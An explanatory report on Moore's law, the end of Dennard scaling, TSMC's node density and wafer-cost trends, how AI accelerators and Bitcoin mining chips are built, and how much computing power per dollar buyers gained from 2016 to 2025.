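# Moore's law and the demand for computing from machine learning and cryptocurrency mining

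## What are Moore's law, AI accelerators and proof-of-work mining?

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on an economical chip doubles about every two years. A transistor is a microscopic electrical switch, and a chip is a piece of silicon that holds many of them, now often tens of billions, wired into circuits. For decades, this doubling made almost every kind of computing cheaper. Machine learning and cryptocurrency mining are newer uses of computing that depend on specialized chips. An AI accelerator is a chip designed mainly to train and run machine-learning models. In proof-of-work mining, which Bitcoin and some other cryptocurrencies use, computers compete to solve a numerical puzzle. The winner may add the next entries to a shared ledger and earns coins.

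### Moore's forecasts of 1965 and 1975

In April 1965, the magazine *Electronics* published a four-page article by Gordon Moore, who ran research and development at Fairchild Semiconductor, an early Californian chipmaker. Moore (1965) explained, in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, how the cost of each component depends on how many are put on one piece of silicon. Adding components (transistors, resistors and so on) spreads the price of the silicon and its package over more of them, but it also makes the circuit more likely to contain a fault, and the maker has to throw faulty circuits away. So at any date, some number of components gives the lowest cost per component. Moore put that number at 50 in 1965 and estimated that it had been doubling every year. He expected it to reach about 1,000 by 1970, at a tenth of the 1965 cost per component, and 65,000 by 1975.

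Moore based his forecast on only five data points, from 1959 to 1964, according to *1965*, an online history page from the Computer History Museum. The forecast still came close. In IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law*, the lithography specialist Chris Mack recounts that by 1975 Intel, which Moore had since co-founded, was preparing memory chips with some 32,000 components, half the number Moore had forecast.

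That year Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, took the growth apart. The number of components on the most complex chips had risen about 65,000-fold since 1959. Chips had become 20 times larger in area, and finer lines let engineers fit 32 times as many components into a given area. Those two multiply to 640, which leaves a factor of about 100. Moore credited it to "circuit and device cleverness", meaning layouts that wasted less space. The newest memory designs had almost no wasted space left, and he thought cleverness could add at most another factor of four. Without it, 640-fold growth in sixteen years is one doubling every 1.7 years or so. Moore's own round figure was a doubling every two years by the end of the decade. (The museum gives a different reason for the revision: newer data included more microprocessors, which were less dense than memories. Moore's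 text rests the change on cleverness.)

### Growth rates and doubling times

Some writers quote growth as a yearly rate and others as a doubling time, so it helps to be able to convert. A quantity that grows by a fraction g each year is (1 + g)^T times as large after T years. Setting that equal to 2 and taking logarithms gives

T = ln 2 / ln(1 + g).

A quantity that grows 41% a year has g = 0.41 and T = 0.693 / 0.344, or two years, which is Moore's revised rate. A quantity that becomes 2.5 times as large each year has g = 1.5 (not 2.5) and T = 0.693 / 0.916 = 0.76 years, or about nine months. With compounding, the first grows about 32-fold in ten years and the second about 9,500-fold.

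### Density, cost and speed

People use the name "Moore's law" for at least three different trends. One is density, the number of transistors per square millimetre. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most of the world's advanced chips, takes this view in TSMC's *Moore's Law is not Dead*, and treats the complaint that chips no longer double in speed as a confusion. (A company that sells density has an interest in that reading.)

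Cost per transistor is closer to what Moore wrote about in 1965. Flamm (2018), in *Measuring Moore's Law*, expressed it as a product:

cost per transistor = cost of processing a unit area of good silicon × silicon area per transistor.

For decades, each new node, or generation of manufacturing, cut the smallest printable dimension by about 30%, which roughly halved the area per transistor (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49). Chipmakers kept the cost per area almost flat, partly by moving to larger silicon discs. By Flamm's formula, the cost per transistor falls 21% a year with a new node every three years, and almost 30% a year with one every two years, the pace from the mid-1990s. Flamm also traces the popular "18 months" version of the law to memory chips, whose capacity quadrupled every three years.

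The formula also shows how the trend could fail while density still rises. Mack wrote in 2015 that the cost per area had been growing by about 10% a year for a decade, while the area per transistor shrank by about 25% a year. At those rates, cost per transistor still falls by 17 or 18% a year (1.10 × 0.75 = 0.825), but it would fall by 25% if cost per area stayed constant. Hutcheson (2025), in *Moore's Law is dead. Long live Moore's Law*, argues that the cost per area now rises faster than density. Intel's *Press Kit* defines the law by both density and cost, as a doubling every two years "with minimal rise in cost", which leaves out the possibility that one trend continues without the other.

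The remaining meaning, speed per dollar, is what most computer buyers cared about. Tuomi's *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* describes how interpretations spread from the cost of making chips to processor performance and then to the economics of computing. The shift was natural given how quickly processors improved. The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) reports that individual processors became roughly 10,000 times faster in the 1980s and 1990s without costing much more or drawing much more power.

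Friedman and Hanbicki (2021), in *Prolegomena To Any Future Device Physics*, would retire the phrase "Moore's law", partly because someone can always find a definition under which the law still holds. Naming the measure each time answers most of that objection. It also matters in practice, because transistor density kept rising during years when the speed of a single processor barely changed.

### Dennard scaling and its end

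More transistors do not by themselves make a chip faster. What tied density to speed was a convenient property of the transistors, which Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974), in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, worked out at IBM. Suppose engineers shrink every dimension of a transistor by a factor κ and lower its voltage by the same factor. For one node κ is about 1.4. Then:

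- κ² as many transistors fit in the same area, which is twice as many;
- each one switches κ times as fast;
- each switching event takes 1/κ³ of the energy, because that energy is proportional to capacitance (the charge a wire holds per volt), which falls by κ, times the square of the voltage, which falls by κ².

Power per unit area is the number of transistors in that area times the switching rate times the energy per switch. These change by factors of κ², κ and 1/κ³, which multiply to 1, so power per unit area stays the same. A chip of the same size can therefore have twice as many transistors, each 1.4 times as fast, without giving off more heat. Moore had already noted in 1965 that smaller structures could run faster at the same power per unit area. Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) points out that without this effect, adding transistors would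 eventually have melted the device.

Voltage could not keep falling as transistors shrank. A transistor turns on when the voltage at its control terminal passes a threshold. Some current leaks through even below the threshold, and the leakage grows exponentially as the threshold is lowered. How fast it grows depends on temperature, not on the transistor's size, so shrinking the transistor doesn't help. Horowitz, Alon and colleagues explain in *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* that once the threshold could fall no further, cutting the supply voltage saved energy only at the expense of speed. From the 130-nanometre node, which arrived around 2002, supply voltages fell slowly if at all. If the voltage is fixed in the calculation above, the energy per switch falls only by a factor of κ. Power per area is then multiplied by κ² × κ × 1/κ = κ², so the same shrink, with the same gain in speed,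 doubles the heat per unit area.

Chips could not accommodate that. Designers had been raising clock speeds (the number of steps a processor takes per second) about twofold per generation, faster than transistors improved, and Horowitz and colleagues found that power per area had already risen 30-fold. The National Research Council committee put the limit for air cooling at about 130 watts per chip. Using clock speed as the measure, the committee estimated that single-processor performance had grown about 100-fold per decade before 2004 and would grow about twofold per decade afterwards. Some sources date the end of Dennard scaling as late as 2007, which is unsurprising because it faded over several nodes.

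Transistors kept getting smaller, though, and designers needed a use for the additional ones that fit on a chip. A chip's power is proportional to its clock speed times the square of its voltage, and a slower circuit can work at a lower voltage. Suppose two processing units, each at half the clock speed, replace one. If their voltage can be 20% lower, the pair does the same work with 2 × ½ × 0.8² = 0.64 times the power. Horowitz and colleagues describe this trade-off of more transistors for less power. Esmaeilzadeh, Blem and colleagues (2011), in *Dark Silicon and the End of Multicore Scaling*, date the shift to 2005, when designers began adding processor cores instead of trying to make a single core faster.

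Parallel computing speeds up work only if the work splits into pieces that can run independently. Much ordinary software does not split well, but computer graphics does, because a chip can work out the colour of one pixel without knowing its neighbour's. The graphics processing unit (GPU) was designed for this kind of work and has thousands of small arithmetic units that run side by side. Machine learning and mining turned out to split just as well.

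### What a machine-learning model computes

A neural network, the kind of model behind modern AI, is a large collection of numbers, called parameters, arranged in tables called matrices. Running a finished model is called inference. A chip turns the input into a list of numbers and multiplies that list by one matrix after another, with some simple operations in between. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so a language model needs roughly 2 FLOP (arithmetic operations on decimal numbers) per parameter in use for every token (a word or part of a word) it handles.

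Training finds the parameters. The chip runs an example through the network, measures the error in the output, then works backwards through the layers to calculate how much each parameter contributed to the error, and adjusts each one slightly. It repeats this over a very large number of examples. The backward calculation takes about twice as many operations as the forward one, which brings training to roughly 6 FLOP per parameter per token. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. One chip doing 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, about the peak of Nvidia's H100 from 2022, would need about 190 years. Developers use thousands of chips at once and have to connect them with very fast links.

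Both jobs are mostly matrix multiplication. Each entry in the resulting matrix is a sum that doesn't depend on any other entry, so thousands of arithmetic units can work on it together. Dean (2019), in *The Deep Learning Revolution and Its Implications for Computer Architecture*, adds that these models tolerate imprecise numbers and need little of the elaborate circuitry that ordinary processors use to predict the next instruction. Using less precise numbers saves a lot of silicon, because the main part of a multiplier grows with the square of the number of digits. By Dean's count, a multiplier for standard 32-bit numbers needs 576 adder circuits, while one for bfloat16, a 16-bit format that Google designed, needs 64.

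Dean recalls an estimate that Google would have had to double the number of computers in its data centres to serve an improved speech-recognition model on ordinary processors. That estimate covered only inference. Google responded with the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), an application-specific integrated circuit (ASIC), which is a chip designed for one kind of task.

### How an AI accelerator is made

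Companies that own no chip factories, such as Nvidia, design most accelerators. Dean says it usually takes 18 to 24 months to get from the start of a design to a working chip in a data centre. The chip then has to stay useful for at least three years, so its designers have to predict what machine learning models will look like years ahead.

The design goes to a foundry, such as TSMC, which makes chips for other companies. The foundry starts with a wafer, a polished silicon disc usually 300 millimetres across. Lithography machines project a pattern of light onto a sensitive coating on the wafer, and other machines etch away or deposit material according to that pattern. The foundry repeats this cycle for each layer. The finished wafer carries a grid of identical circuits, which a saw cuts into separate pieces called dies. Foundries sell their capacity by the wafer.

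TSMC describes a chip's cost as proportional to its area, but defects raise the cost of large dies further. If defects fall at random, with an average of D per square centimetre, the share of dies of area A that have none is e^(−AD). At 0.1 defects per square centimetre, about 90% of one-square-centimetre dies have no defects, compared with 45% of eight-square-centimetre dies, which are near the largest that AI companies use. Manufacturers make many of the defective dies usable by switching off the faulty sections.

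The processor die also needs memory close by, because its arithmetic units sit idle when data arrive late. According to TSMC, most of the energy used in training goes to memory and its connections rather than to arithmetic. Accelerators therefore use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory dies that specialist memory companies make in their own factories. The last big step is packaging. TSMC's process, CoWoS (short for "chip on wafer on substrate"), mounts the processor dies and HBM stacks side by side on an interposer, a thin layer with very fine wiring, and attaches the assembly to a base that connects it to a circuit board. A shortage of wafers, HBM or packaging is enough to hold up the finished product.

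### Hashing and the mining race

A hash function turns any piece of data into a number of fixed length, which in Bitcoin is 256 binary digits. The same data always give the same number, but the smallest change gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find data that produce a chosen result other than by trial and error. A miner gathers recent transactions into a block, adds an arbitrary number, hashes the lot and checks whether the result is below a target set by the network's rules. If it isn't, the miner changes the arbitrary number and tries again. A target that requires the first 20 binary digits to be zero takes about a million attempts on average (2²⁰), and each further zero doubles the work. Bitcoin's real target is far harder. The first miner to succeed publishes the block and collects new coins and transaction fees, and everyone else can check the answer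 almost instantly. No attempt depends on any other, so a miner's chance of winning is its share of the network's hash rate, the total number of attempts per second. Bitcoin miners use ASICs that contain many copies of the hashing circuit and do nothing else. These chips work with whole numbers and store almost no data, so they need neither HBM nor CoWoS. Some other cryptocurrencies chose puzzles that need a lot of memory, and GPUs were often better at those.

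## Are transistors still getting denser and cheaper?

AI accelerators and mining chips improve when a foundry fits more transistors into a square millimetre or charges less for each one. Foundries are still raising density, though by much less per node than ten years ago. The cost per transistor seems to have stopped falling, and at the newest node it has probably risen. The evidence on cost is much weaker, because TSMC publishes its density gains but keeps its wafer prices confidential.

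### Density from N7 to A16

A node's name no longer gives the length of anything on the chip. TSMC wrote in 2019, while preparing its "5-nanometre" node (N5), that a typical transistor gate was about 20 nanometres long. The ratios between nodes are more useful. TSMC (2019) reported that N5 had 1.8 times the logic density of N7, meaning the density of the circuits that calculate, and TSMC (2022) reported that N3 had up to 1.6 times that of N5. The ratios for newer nodes come from TSMC's *Optimized for Mobile and AI*. TSMC now also gives a lower figure for a whole chip, which includes memory and analog circuits.

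| Node | Compared with | Logic density | Whole-chip density | Volume production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N5 | N7 | 1.8× | not stated | 2020 |
| N3 | N5 | up to 1.6× | not stated | December 2022 |
| N2 | N3E | 1.2× | 1.15× | fourth quarter of 2025 |
| A16 | N2P | not stated | up to 1.10× | planned for late 2026 |

(N3E is an improved N3. The N2 ratios are for N2P, a faster version with the same design rules.)

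TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said high-volume production of N2 began in the fourth quarter of 2025, according to the earnings-call transcript in 张 (2026), *台积电法说会*. Live in the Future, a technology site, treats the second quarter of 2026 as N2's first shipping quarter. Both can be right, since a wafer spends months in the factory before TSMC can bill for it. Design & Reuse's *TSMC Completes Development of 1.6nm A16 Process; Mass Production Set for Q4* (2026) reported in August that A16's development was complete.

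Together, the N3 and N2 gains increased logic density by a factor of 1.6 × 1.2 = 1.92 between 2020 and the end of 2025. At Moore's revised rate, density would have doubled in two years. By TSMC's figures, N7 had three times the logic density of N16, which entered production about four years earlier. That is a doubling about every two and a half years, so most of the slowdown is recent.

In *Declining density scaling trend for TSMC nodes*, a thread on an engineers' forum, Chen plotted the same ratios and pointed out that even N5 fell short of the classic doubling. By his figures, the tightest spacing between wires shrank by the traditional 30% from N7 to N5, from 40 nanometres to 28, but by only 18% from N5 to N3E, to 23 nanometres. One chip designer in the thread says the spacing of gates and wires has pretty much stopped shrinking, and describes N2 as N3 with a new kind of transistor. Another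 participant thinks this understates the improvement at N3, where the wires did move closer together, but agrees that the spacing looks roughly unchanged at N2.

If the wires are barely closer together, the extra density has to come from better layouts. From N16 to N3, TSMC's transistors were finFETs, in which current flows through thin upright fins of silicon. A transistor with more fins carries more current but takes up more room. N3 lets designers mix rows of small one-fin cells with rows of larger two-fin cells, so only the circuits that need more speed take up more area.

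On-chip memory gains much less from this. The data a processor is about to use is kept in SRAM, which stores each bit in a cell of about six transistors. According to SemiWiki, SRAM can often take up over half of a chip. The densest cells already use one fin per transistor, in a layout that engineers have been tightening for decades. The transistors in a cell also have to match closely or the cell may lose its bit, and random differences between transistors grow as the transistors shrink. A participant in Chen's thread says TSMC quoted only a 5% gain in SRAM density for the first version of N3, and that microscope images show a memory cell larger than N5's.

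The effect on a whole chip depends on its mix of circuits. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's 2nm N2 process node enters production this year* (2025) says that TSMC's whole-chip density figure assumes 50% logic, 30% SRAM and 20% analog circuits. The estimates here treat those as shares of the old chip's area. With N2P's whole-chip density gain of 1.15 times, the same chip needs 1/1.15 = 0.87 of the area. Logic, at 1.2 times the density, takes 0.5/1.2 = 0.42 of the old area. That leaves 0.45 for the memory and analog circuits that used to take 0.5, so they became only about 10% denser. On N3, with logic 1.6 times as dense, SRAM 1.05 times as dense and analog unchanged, the new area is 0.31 + 0.29 + 0.20 = 0.80. The whole chip is therefore about 25% denser, compared with 60% for logic alone.

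### What a transistor costs

With the wafer price and the yield put in, Flamm's formula becomes

cost per transistor = wafer price / (transistors per unit area × usable area × yield),

where yield is the share of dies that work. The usable area is a little less than the full 70,700 square millimetres of a 300-millimetre wafer, because whole dies do not fit along the edge.

The available wafer prices come from press and analyst reports, not from TSMC. HWCooling's *TSMC’s 1.6nm chips will be unprecedentedly expensive*, which relays the newspaper China Times and Tom's Hardware, gives $10,000 for N7, $16,000 for N5, $18,000 to $20,000 for N3, around $30,000 for N2 and up to $45,000 for A16. *The end of automatic cost decline*, from the consultancy Simon-Kucher, also gives $20,000 for N3 and $30,000 for N2. Live in the Future's *TSMC's 2nm Wafers Cost $30,000 Each* (2026) gives the same two prices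 but lists HWCooling among its sources, so the agreement among these reports is weak confirmation.

At those prices, an N2 wafer costs 1.5 times as much as an N3 wafer. Live in the Future puts peak density at about 292 million transistors per square millimetre for N3 and 359 million for N2, a ratio of 1.23, while TSMC's whole-chip ratio is 1.15. If yield stays the same, each transistor costs 22% (1.5/1.23 = 1.22) to 30% (1.5/1.15 = 1.30) more on N2. (With N3 at $18,000 a wafer, the increase would be 36 to 45%.) Cost per transistor would have stayed flat if an N2 wafer sold for $23,000 to $24,600, about a fifth less than the reported price. New nodes also tend to have lower yields than mature ones, so the increase would be larger at first and shrink as N2's yield improves.

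The cost per transistor is much less certain than how it has changed. Live in the Future estimates $1.32 per billion transistors for N5, while Bajarin (2026), in *Foundry Economics in the AI Age*, estimates about $5.40 for a large AI die. Applying the formula to a real chip removes most of that gap. Nvidia's H100, made on a version of N5, has 80 billion transistors on 814 square millimetres, or 98 million per square millimetre, compared with the node's peak of 171 million. About 63 such dies fit on a wafer, so at $16,000 a wafer each die costs $254, or $3.20 per billion transistors. If 44% of the dies have no defects, as expected with 0.1 defects per square centimetre, and the manufacturer discards the rest, the cost rises to $7.20. Manufacturers salvage many defective dies, so a cost between $3.20 and $7.20 is plausible.

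N2 wafers are also expensive to make, not just to buy, at least this early. TSMC's gross margin, the share of revenue left after manufacturing costs, was 66.4% in the third quarter of 2026, so its high prices could simply reflect customers' lack of an alternative supplier. But Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (2026) attributes a fall in the margin from the previous quarter to growing N2 shipments. N2 wafers must therefore have earned TSMC less than its average margin, despite their high price.

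Scarcity can also make transistors more expensive without any change in manufacturing, most visibly on existing nodes. *TSMC eyes price hikes of up to 25% on chip production services* (Shilov, 2026) reports that TSMC plans to raise its base prices for advanced nodes by 5 to 10% in 2027, and to add 10 to 15% for customers who want more AI and server capacity than they first ordered. TechSpot's *Wafer prices may climb up to 20% next year* (2026) cites a forecast by the research firm TrendForce that prices will rise by 5 to 20% across the foundry industry.

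### When did the cost stop falling?

Some engineers say transistors stopped getting cheaper in about 2012. Live in the Future reports that Milind Shah, an engineer at Google, presented data at the chip conference IEDM in which the cost of 100 million logic gates had been flat since the 28-nanometre node. In the article's table, however, the cost per billion transistors falls from $2.77 at 28 nanometres to $0.97 at N3. That is a fall of about 9% a year, half the rate of 18% a year from 2004 to 2011.

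Bajarin's model puts the turning point later, with cost per transistor falling only marginally through N3E and then rising. He estimates a cost of about $11 per billion transistors for A16, twice the N5 figure, with a range from the high single digits to the low teens. He says he is more confident of the slope than of the exact level.

Part of the disagreement comes from using different measures of density. Between N5 and N3, the reported wafer price rose by a quarter, from $16,000 to $20,000. With the 1.6-fold gain in logic density, the cost per transistor falls by 22%, but with the whole-chip gain of about 1.25 it doesn't fall. Live in the Future uses peak logic density, which gives the more favourable answer, while Bajarin modelled large AI dies and included their losses. From N5 to A16, the wafer price rises 2.8-fold and whole-chip density about 1.6-fold, so the cost per transistor rises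 about 1.8-fold, fairly close to Bajarin's doubling.

Shah's result is harder to reconcile with these prices, because he counted logic gates, the part of the chip that shrank most. He must have assumed higher wafer prices, lower yields or lower density than TSMC advertises. The decline in cost per transistor probably slowed sharply after 28 nanometres, had more or less ended for large AI chips by N3, and turned into a rise at N2.

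Hutcheson, in *The Chip Insider®– Moore’s Law broken?*, recalls that in the 1990s Moore expected the law to fail if the cost per unit area rose by more than 30%. By the reported prices, N5 exceeded that limit with a 60% increase over N7, yet its logic transistors still became about 11% cheaper because density rose by 80%. Transistors get cheaper as long as density grows faster than the wafer price. Hutcheson points out that general inflation alone can now outpace density, since 4% a year adds 8.2% over two years, which is more than a density gain of 7%, the low end of the published range for A16.

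TSMC expects the decline in cost to continue. It says in its 2025 annual report that its A14 node, due in 2028, will improve on N2 in cost as well as in speed, power and density, but it gives no figure for the cost.

### Density and energy as the buyer's measure

The industry's other reply is that cost per transistor has become the wrong measure. TSMC advertises energy savings alongside density: N2P uses 36% less power than N3E at the same speed, and A16 another 15 to 20% less than N2P. Bajarin reports that the largest buyers now compare chips by throughput per watt and by the tokens they get per dollar of infrastructure. Simon-Kucher wants chipmakers to set prices by the value a chip delivers, and to stop promising customers yearly reductions. (It sells advice on pricing.)

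A rough calculation suggests that electricity savings could pay for much of the added cost of making a chip on a better node, even before counting cooling or any gain in speed. An accelerator that draws one kilowatt for four years uses about 35,000 kilowatt-hours. If a better node saves a quarter of that, the owner saves about $700 at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. Live in the Future estimates that moving a data-centre GPU to N2 adds $500 to $1,000 to its manufacturing cost. The saving applies only to the processor die, though, and a good part of an accelerator's power goes to memory and links.

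This explains why some customers, especially those with large electricity bills and high revenue per chip, keep buying the transistors, but it does not make them cheaper. Makers of cheap chips are less able to absorb higher prices. TechSpot reports that Taiwanese design firms cannot absorb the 2027 increases in full, and that some are prepared to drop products or leave markets if customers refuse to share the cost.

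The fixed cost of a design widens the gap. HWCooling cites an estimate that developing a chip for N2 costs up to $725 million, which would add about $7 to each of 100 million phones or $725 to each of a million chips. Many designers therefore split a product into several smaller dies and use the newest node only for the parts that benefit. Computing power per dollar in a finished accelerator also depends on its design and number formats, so it can keep improving even when the cost per transistor does not.

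### Why each node costs more

Simon-Kucher puts the cost of a leading-edge factory at $15 to $20 billion, more than twice that of a factory for the 14-nanometre generation in the 2010s. According to Bajarin, equipping a factory to make 50,000 wafers a month cost about $16 billion at N5 and costs an estimated $28 to $30 billion at N2 and A16. Chipmakers once reused 60 to 70% of their equipment when they moved to a new generation, but he says that share is falling sharply because the new transistors and wiring need different machines.

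If the plant runs at full capacity and its owner writes it off over five years, or three million wafers, the capital cost per wafer is about $5,300 at N5 and $9,700 at N2. The difference of roughly $4,300 accounts for about 30% of the $14,000 rise in the reported price. The rest has to come from additional processing steps, materials, research and profit.

The most expensive machines are for lithography. Since N5, TSMC has relied on extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, to print the finest layers. The tightest spacing of parallel lines that a single exposure can print is

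minimum spacing = wavelength / (2 × NA),

where NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the optics collect. Current EUV machines have an NA of 0.33, which gives a limit of 20.5 nanometres. The 23-nanometre wires of N3E are already close to it. Going much further means exposing the same layer more than once, which takes more machine time, or buying machines with better optics. The "High-NA" version, with an NA of 0.55, brings the limit down to 12.3 nanometres. Simon-Kucher gives prices of around $220 million for a current EUV machine and $380 million for a High-NA one. Wei told analysts that TSMC would adopt High-NA in 2030, when he expects it to be mature and cheap enough for volume production.

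Few companies can keep paying to make leading-edge chips. Simon-Kucher counts a dozen leading-edge manufacturers in 2000, six in 2010 and three in 2026.

Research has become more expensive as well. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and colleagues, 2020) estimates the effective number of researchers behind the growth in transistor counts by dividing the research spending of chipmakers and their suppliers by the wage of skilled workers. From 1971 to 2014, that number rose 18-fold while transistor counts grew by about 35% a year. Each doubling therefore took about 18 times as many researchers at the end of the period as at the start, and research productivity halved roughly every ten years. The period ends before most of the slowdown in density, so the recent figures are probably worse. TSMC's research spending rose by a fifth in 2025, to about NT$246 billion, though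 some of that goes to packaging and older kinds of chip.

### How much room is left

The newest nodes rely on two structural changes. N2 replaces the upright fins with a stack of nanosheets, which are thin horizontal layers of silicon. TechSpot explains that the gate surrounds each sheet completely, which gives it better control of the current and reduces leakage. A16 then moves the power wires to the back of the wafer, which frees space for signal wires on the front. TSMC connects the power wires directly to each transistor. AnandTech's *TSMC's 1.6nm Technology Announced for Late 2026* reports TSMC's claim that this method saves the most area of those available but is also the most complex and expensive to implement.

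TSMC expects its A14 process, due in 2028, to have more than 20% higher logic density than N2. TSMC (2026) says A13, due in 2029, will need 6% less area than A14. Together, these improvements would make logic about 1.28 times as dense as at N2 in roughly four years. At that pace, density would double in about a decade.

Stacking offers more room for increasing density than shrinking transistors. TSMC intends to produce CoWoS packages with about ten large processor dies and 20 stacks of HBM by 2028, and to stack one A14 die directly on another by 2029. For later chips, it has suggested channels made of materials a few atoms thick, which could allow several layers of transistors on one piece of silicon. Stacking finished dies puts more transistors in a package, but the foundry still has to process a wafer for every layer, so each transistor costs about as much as before. The inner layers are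 also hard to cool. In its annual report, TSMC calls this a critical issue and describes experiments with aluminium nitride films that conduct heat out of the stack.

Energy efficiency has a limit too. Erasing one bit of information at room temperature takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, according to Landauer's principle. Real circuits need far more, because they have to switch reliably and charge their wires, and they lose energy to leakage. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimated the minimum for each of these in CMOS, the type of circuit used in nearly all present chips. The resulting ceiling was about 4.7 × 10¹⁵ four-bit operations per joule, roughly 200 times the efficiency of processors at the time. If every node cut energy per operation by a third, about what TSMC states for N3 and N2P, reaching that ceiling would take 13 nodes,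 or around four decades with a new node every three years or so. The cost of building each node is likely to slow the industry well before then.

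## How fast does the computing power a dollar buys improve?

Nvidia's H100, from 2022, and its GB300, from 2025, both come from versions of TSMC's N5 node. A dollar spent on a GB300 nevertheless buys 2.3 times as much peak speed as a dollar spent on an H100 at its 2025 price. Buyers of accelerators pay for speed, not for transistors, and three ratios connect the two:

speed per dollar = (speed / transistors) × (transistors / manufacturing cost) × (manufacturing cost / price).

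The stalled cost per transistor limits only the middle ratio, and only partly, because an accelerator's manufacturing cost also includes memory and packaging. Better design raises the first ratio, and a smaller profit margin raises the last.

### What buyers got from 2023 to 2025

The best measurement so far was published in 2026 by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. It divided the total peak performance of the chips sold in each quarter, from early 2023 to the end of 2025, by what buyers paid for them in 2025 dollars. Each chip model therefore counts in proportion to the money spent on it. The data cover 24 chip models from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon, Huawei and Cambricon. Epoch AI measured performance in bit-operations, which are operations multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers they work on. A chip that does twice as many 8-bit as 16-bit operations per second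 therefore has the same score in both formats.

On this measure, a dollar bought 5.6 × 10¹¹ bit-operations per second in early 2023 and 1.4 × 10¹² at the end of 2025. The fitted growth rate is 49% a year (90% interval: 36 to 66%), or a doubling every 1.7 years (1.4 to 2.3). Without the inflation adjustment, the growth rate is 45% a year.

The growth was 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly 100% a year as buyers switched to Blackwell, the Nvidia generation that includes the GB200 and GB300. The averages and shares below are calculated from Epoch AI's figures for each chip.

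| Quarter | Average performance per dollar (H100 at its 2025 price = 1) | Blackwell's share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| Q1 2023 | 0.92 | 0% |
| Q2 2024 | 0.98 | 0% |
| Q4 2024 | 1.29 | 20% |
| Q2 2025 | 1.96 | 60% |
| Q4 2025 | 2.33 | 79% |

Comparing only the first and last quarters gives growth of about 40% a year. The fitted line is steeper because the series is flat at the start, climbs in the middle and levels off again, with a gain of only 2 or 3% in the final quarter. The twelve quarters include only one change of hardware generation, so the interval understates the uncertainty in the long-run rate. Nvidia was already shipping the next generation, Vera Rubin, in November 2026, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). The new generation may bring another jump in computing power per dollar.

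A small part of the rise came from a change in which chips were bought rather than from better technology. The H20, a slowed-down chip that Nvidia designed to comply with US export rules for China, offered about a third of the H100's performance per dollar. It accounted for a tenth of all spending in early 2025 and none by the end of the year, which raised the average.

### From the P100 to the GB300

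In 2025 dollars, the GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as Nvidia's P100 did at its launch in 2016, but it has roughly 200 times the performance. Performance per dollar therefore rose about 37-fold in nine years, which again works out at 49% a year.

The factor of 200 follows from Nvidia's figures for the two chips. The P100 for standard servers did 18.7 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and the GB300 does 15,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second. Multiplying each rate by its number of bits gives 299 trillion for the P100 and 60,000 trillion for the GB300, a ratio of about 200.

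Transistor counts and silicon areas can be used to roughly separate the gains from denser transistors from the gains from more silicon. The P100 had 15.3 billion transistors on 610 square millimetres of silicon (Nvidia, *Inside Pascal*, 2016). Blackwell has 208 billion on a little over 1,600 square millimetres, according to a Hot Chips conference presentation by Nvidia engineers Tirumala and Wong (2024). A lithography machine cannot pattern that much silicon in one exposure, so Nvidia joins two dies of nearly the maximum size.

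| Source of the gain | Factor |
|---|---|
| More silicon, from using two large dies | 2.6 |
| More transistors per square millimetre | 5.2 |
| Matrix units, clock speed and other design changes | 9.8 |
| Additional speed in 4-bit arithmetic | 1.5 |
| Product | 200 |

The factor of 1.5 comes from the GB300 doing three times as many 4-bit operations as 8-bit ones, when the narrower format alone would only double the number. The factor of 9.8 is what remains after accounting for the other three.

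Dividing by price shows more clearly how much of the improvement comes from manufacturing and how much from design. A GB300 has 13.6 times as many transistors and costs 5.5 times as much, so a dollar buys 2.5 times as many transistors. A doubling every two years would have given 23 times as many. The remaining factor of 15 in computing power per dollar comes from getting more speed out of each transistor.

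### Matrix units and narrower numbers

On the P100, an instruction did one or two multiplications and additions. Before a processor can do any arithmetic, it has to fetch the instruction, decode it and collect the numbers. *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (Dally, 2024), a talk by Nvidia's chief scientist, puts the energy used by these steps at 30 picojoules on an older 45-nanometre process, 20 times the 1.5 picojoules used by a 16-bit multiply-and-add.

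In 2017 Nvidia introduced tensor cores, units that multiply small matrices in one step. The first version multiplied two 4×4 matrices, doing 64 multiply-and-adds per clock cycle. Dally puts the arithmetic in a matrix instruction at 110 picojoules and the overhead at the same 30 picojoules, so the overhead now uses about a quarter as much energy as the arithmetic.

Using numbers with fewer bits also makes chips faster. It saves less space on wires and storage than on multipliers, and in practice halving the number of bits usually doubles the speed. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) estimated that tensor cores run 16-bit arithmetic about 8 times as fast as the same chip runs ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, and 8-bit integer arithmetic about 13 times as fast. For the H100, its 8-bit integer figure was 30 times. A later Epoch AI page gives 59 times for the same chip, almost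 exactly double, presumably because it includes sparsity, a feature that skips half the work when at least two of every four numbers are zero.

The GB300 is about 800 times as fast as the P100, rather than 200, if we count operations in the narrowest format each chip supports without weighting them by their number of bits. Which figure a developer should use depends on how few bits the model tolerates. Four bits can represent only 16 values, so Nvidia's format gives each group of 16 numbers a shared 8-bit scale, which brings storage to 4.5 bits per number. Nvidia reports that accuracy is often within about 1% of the 8-bit result, and presents the format mainly for inference. Training tends to need more precision. For a developer who trains in 8 bits, the GB300 provides 134 times as many bit-operations per second as the P100 and about 24 times as many per dollar. That gain per dollar is equivalent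 to 42% a year.

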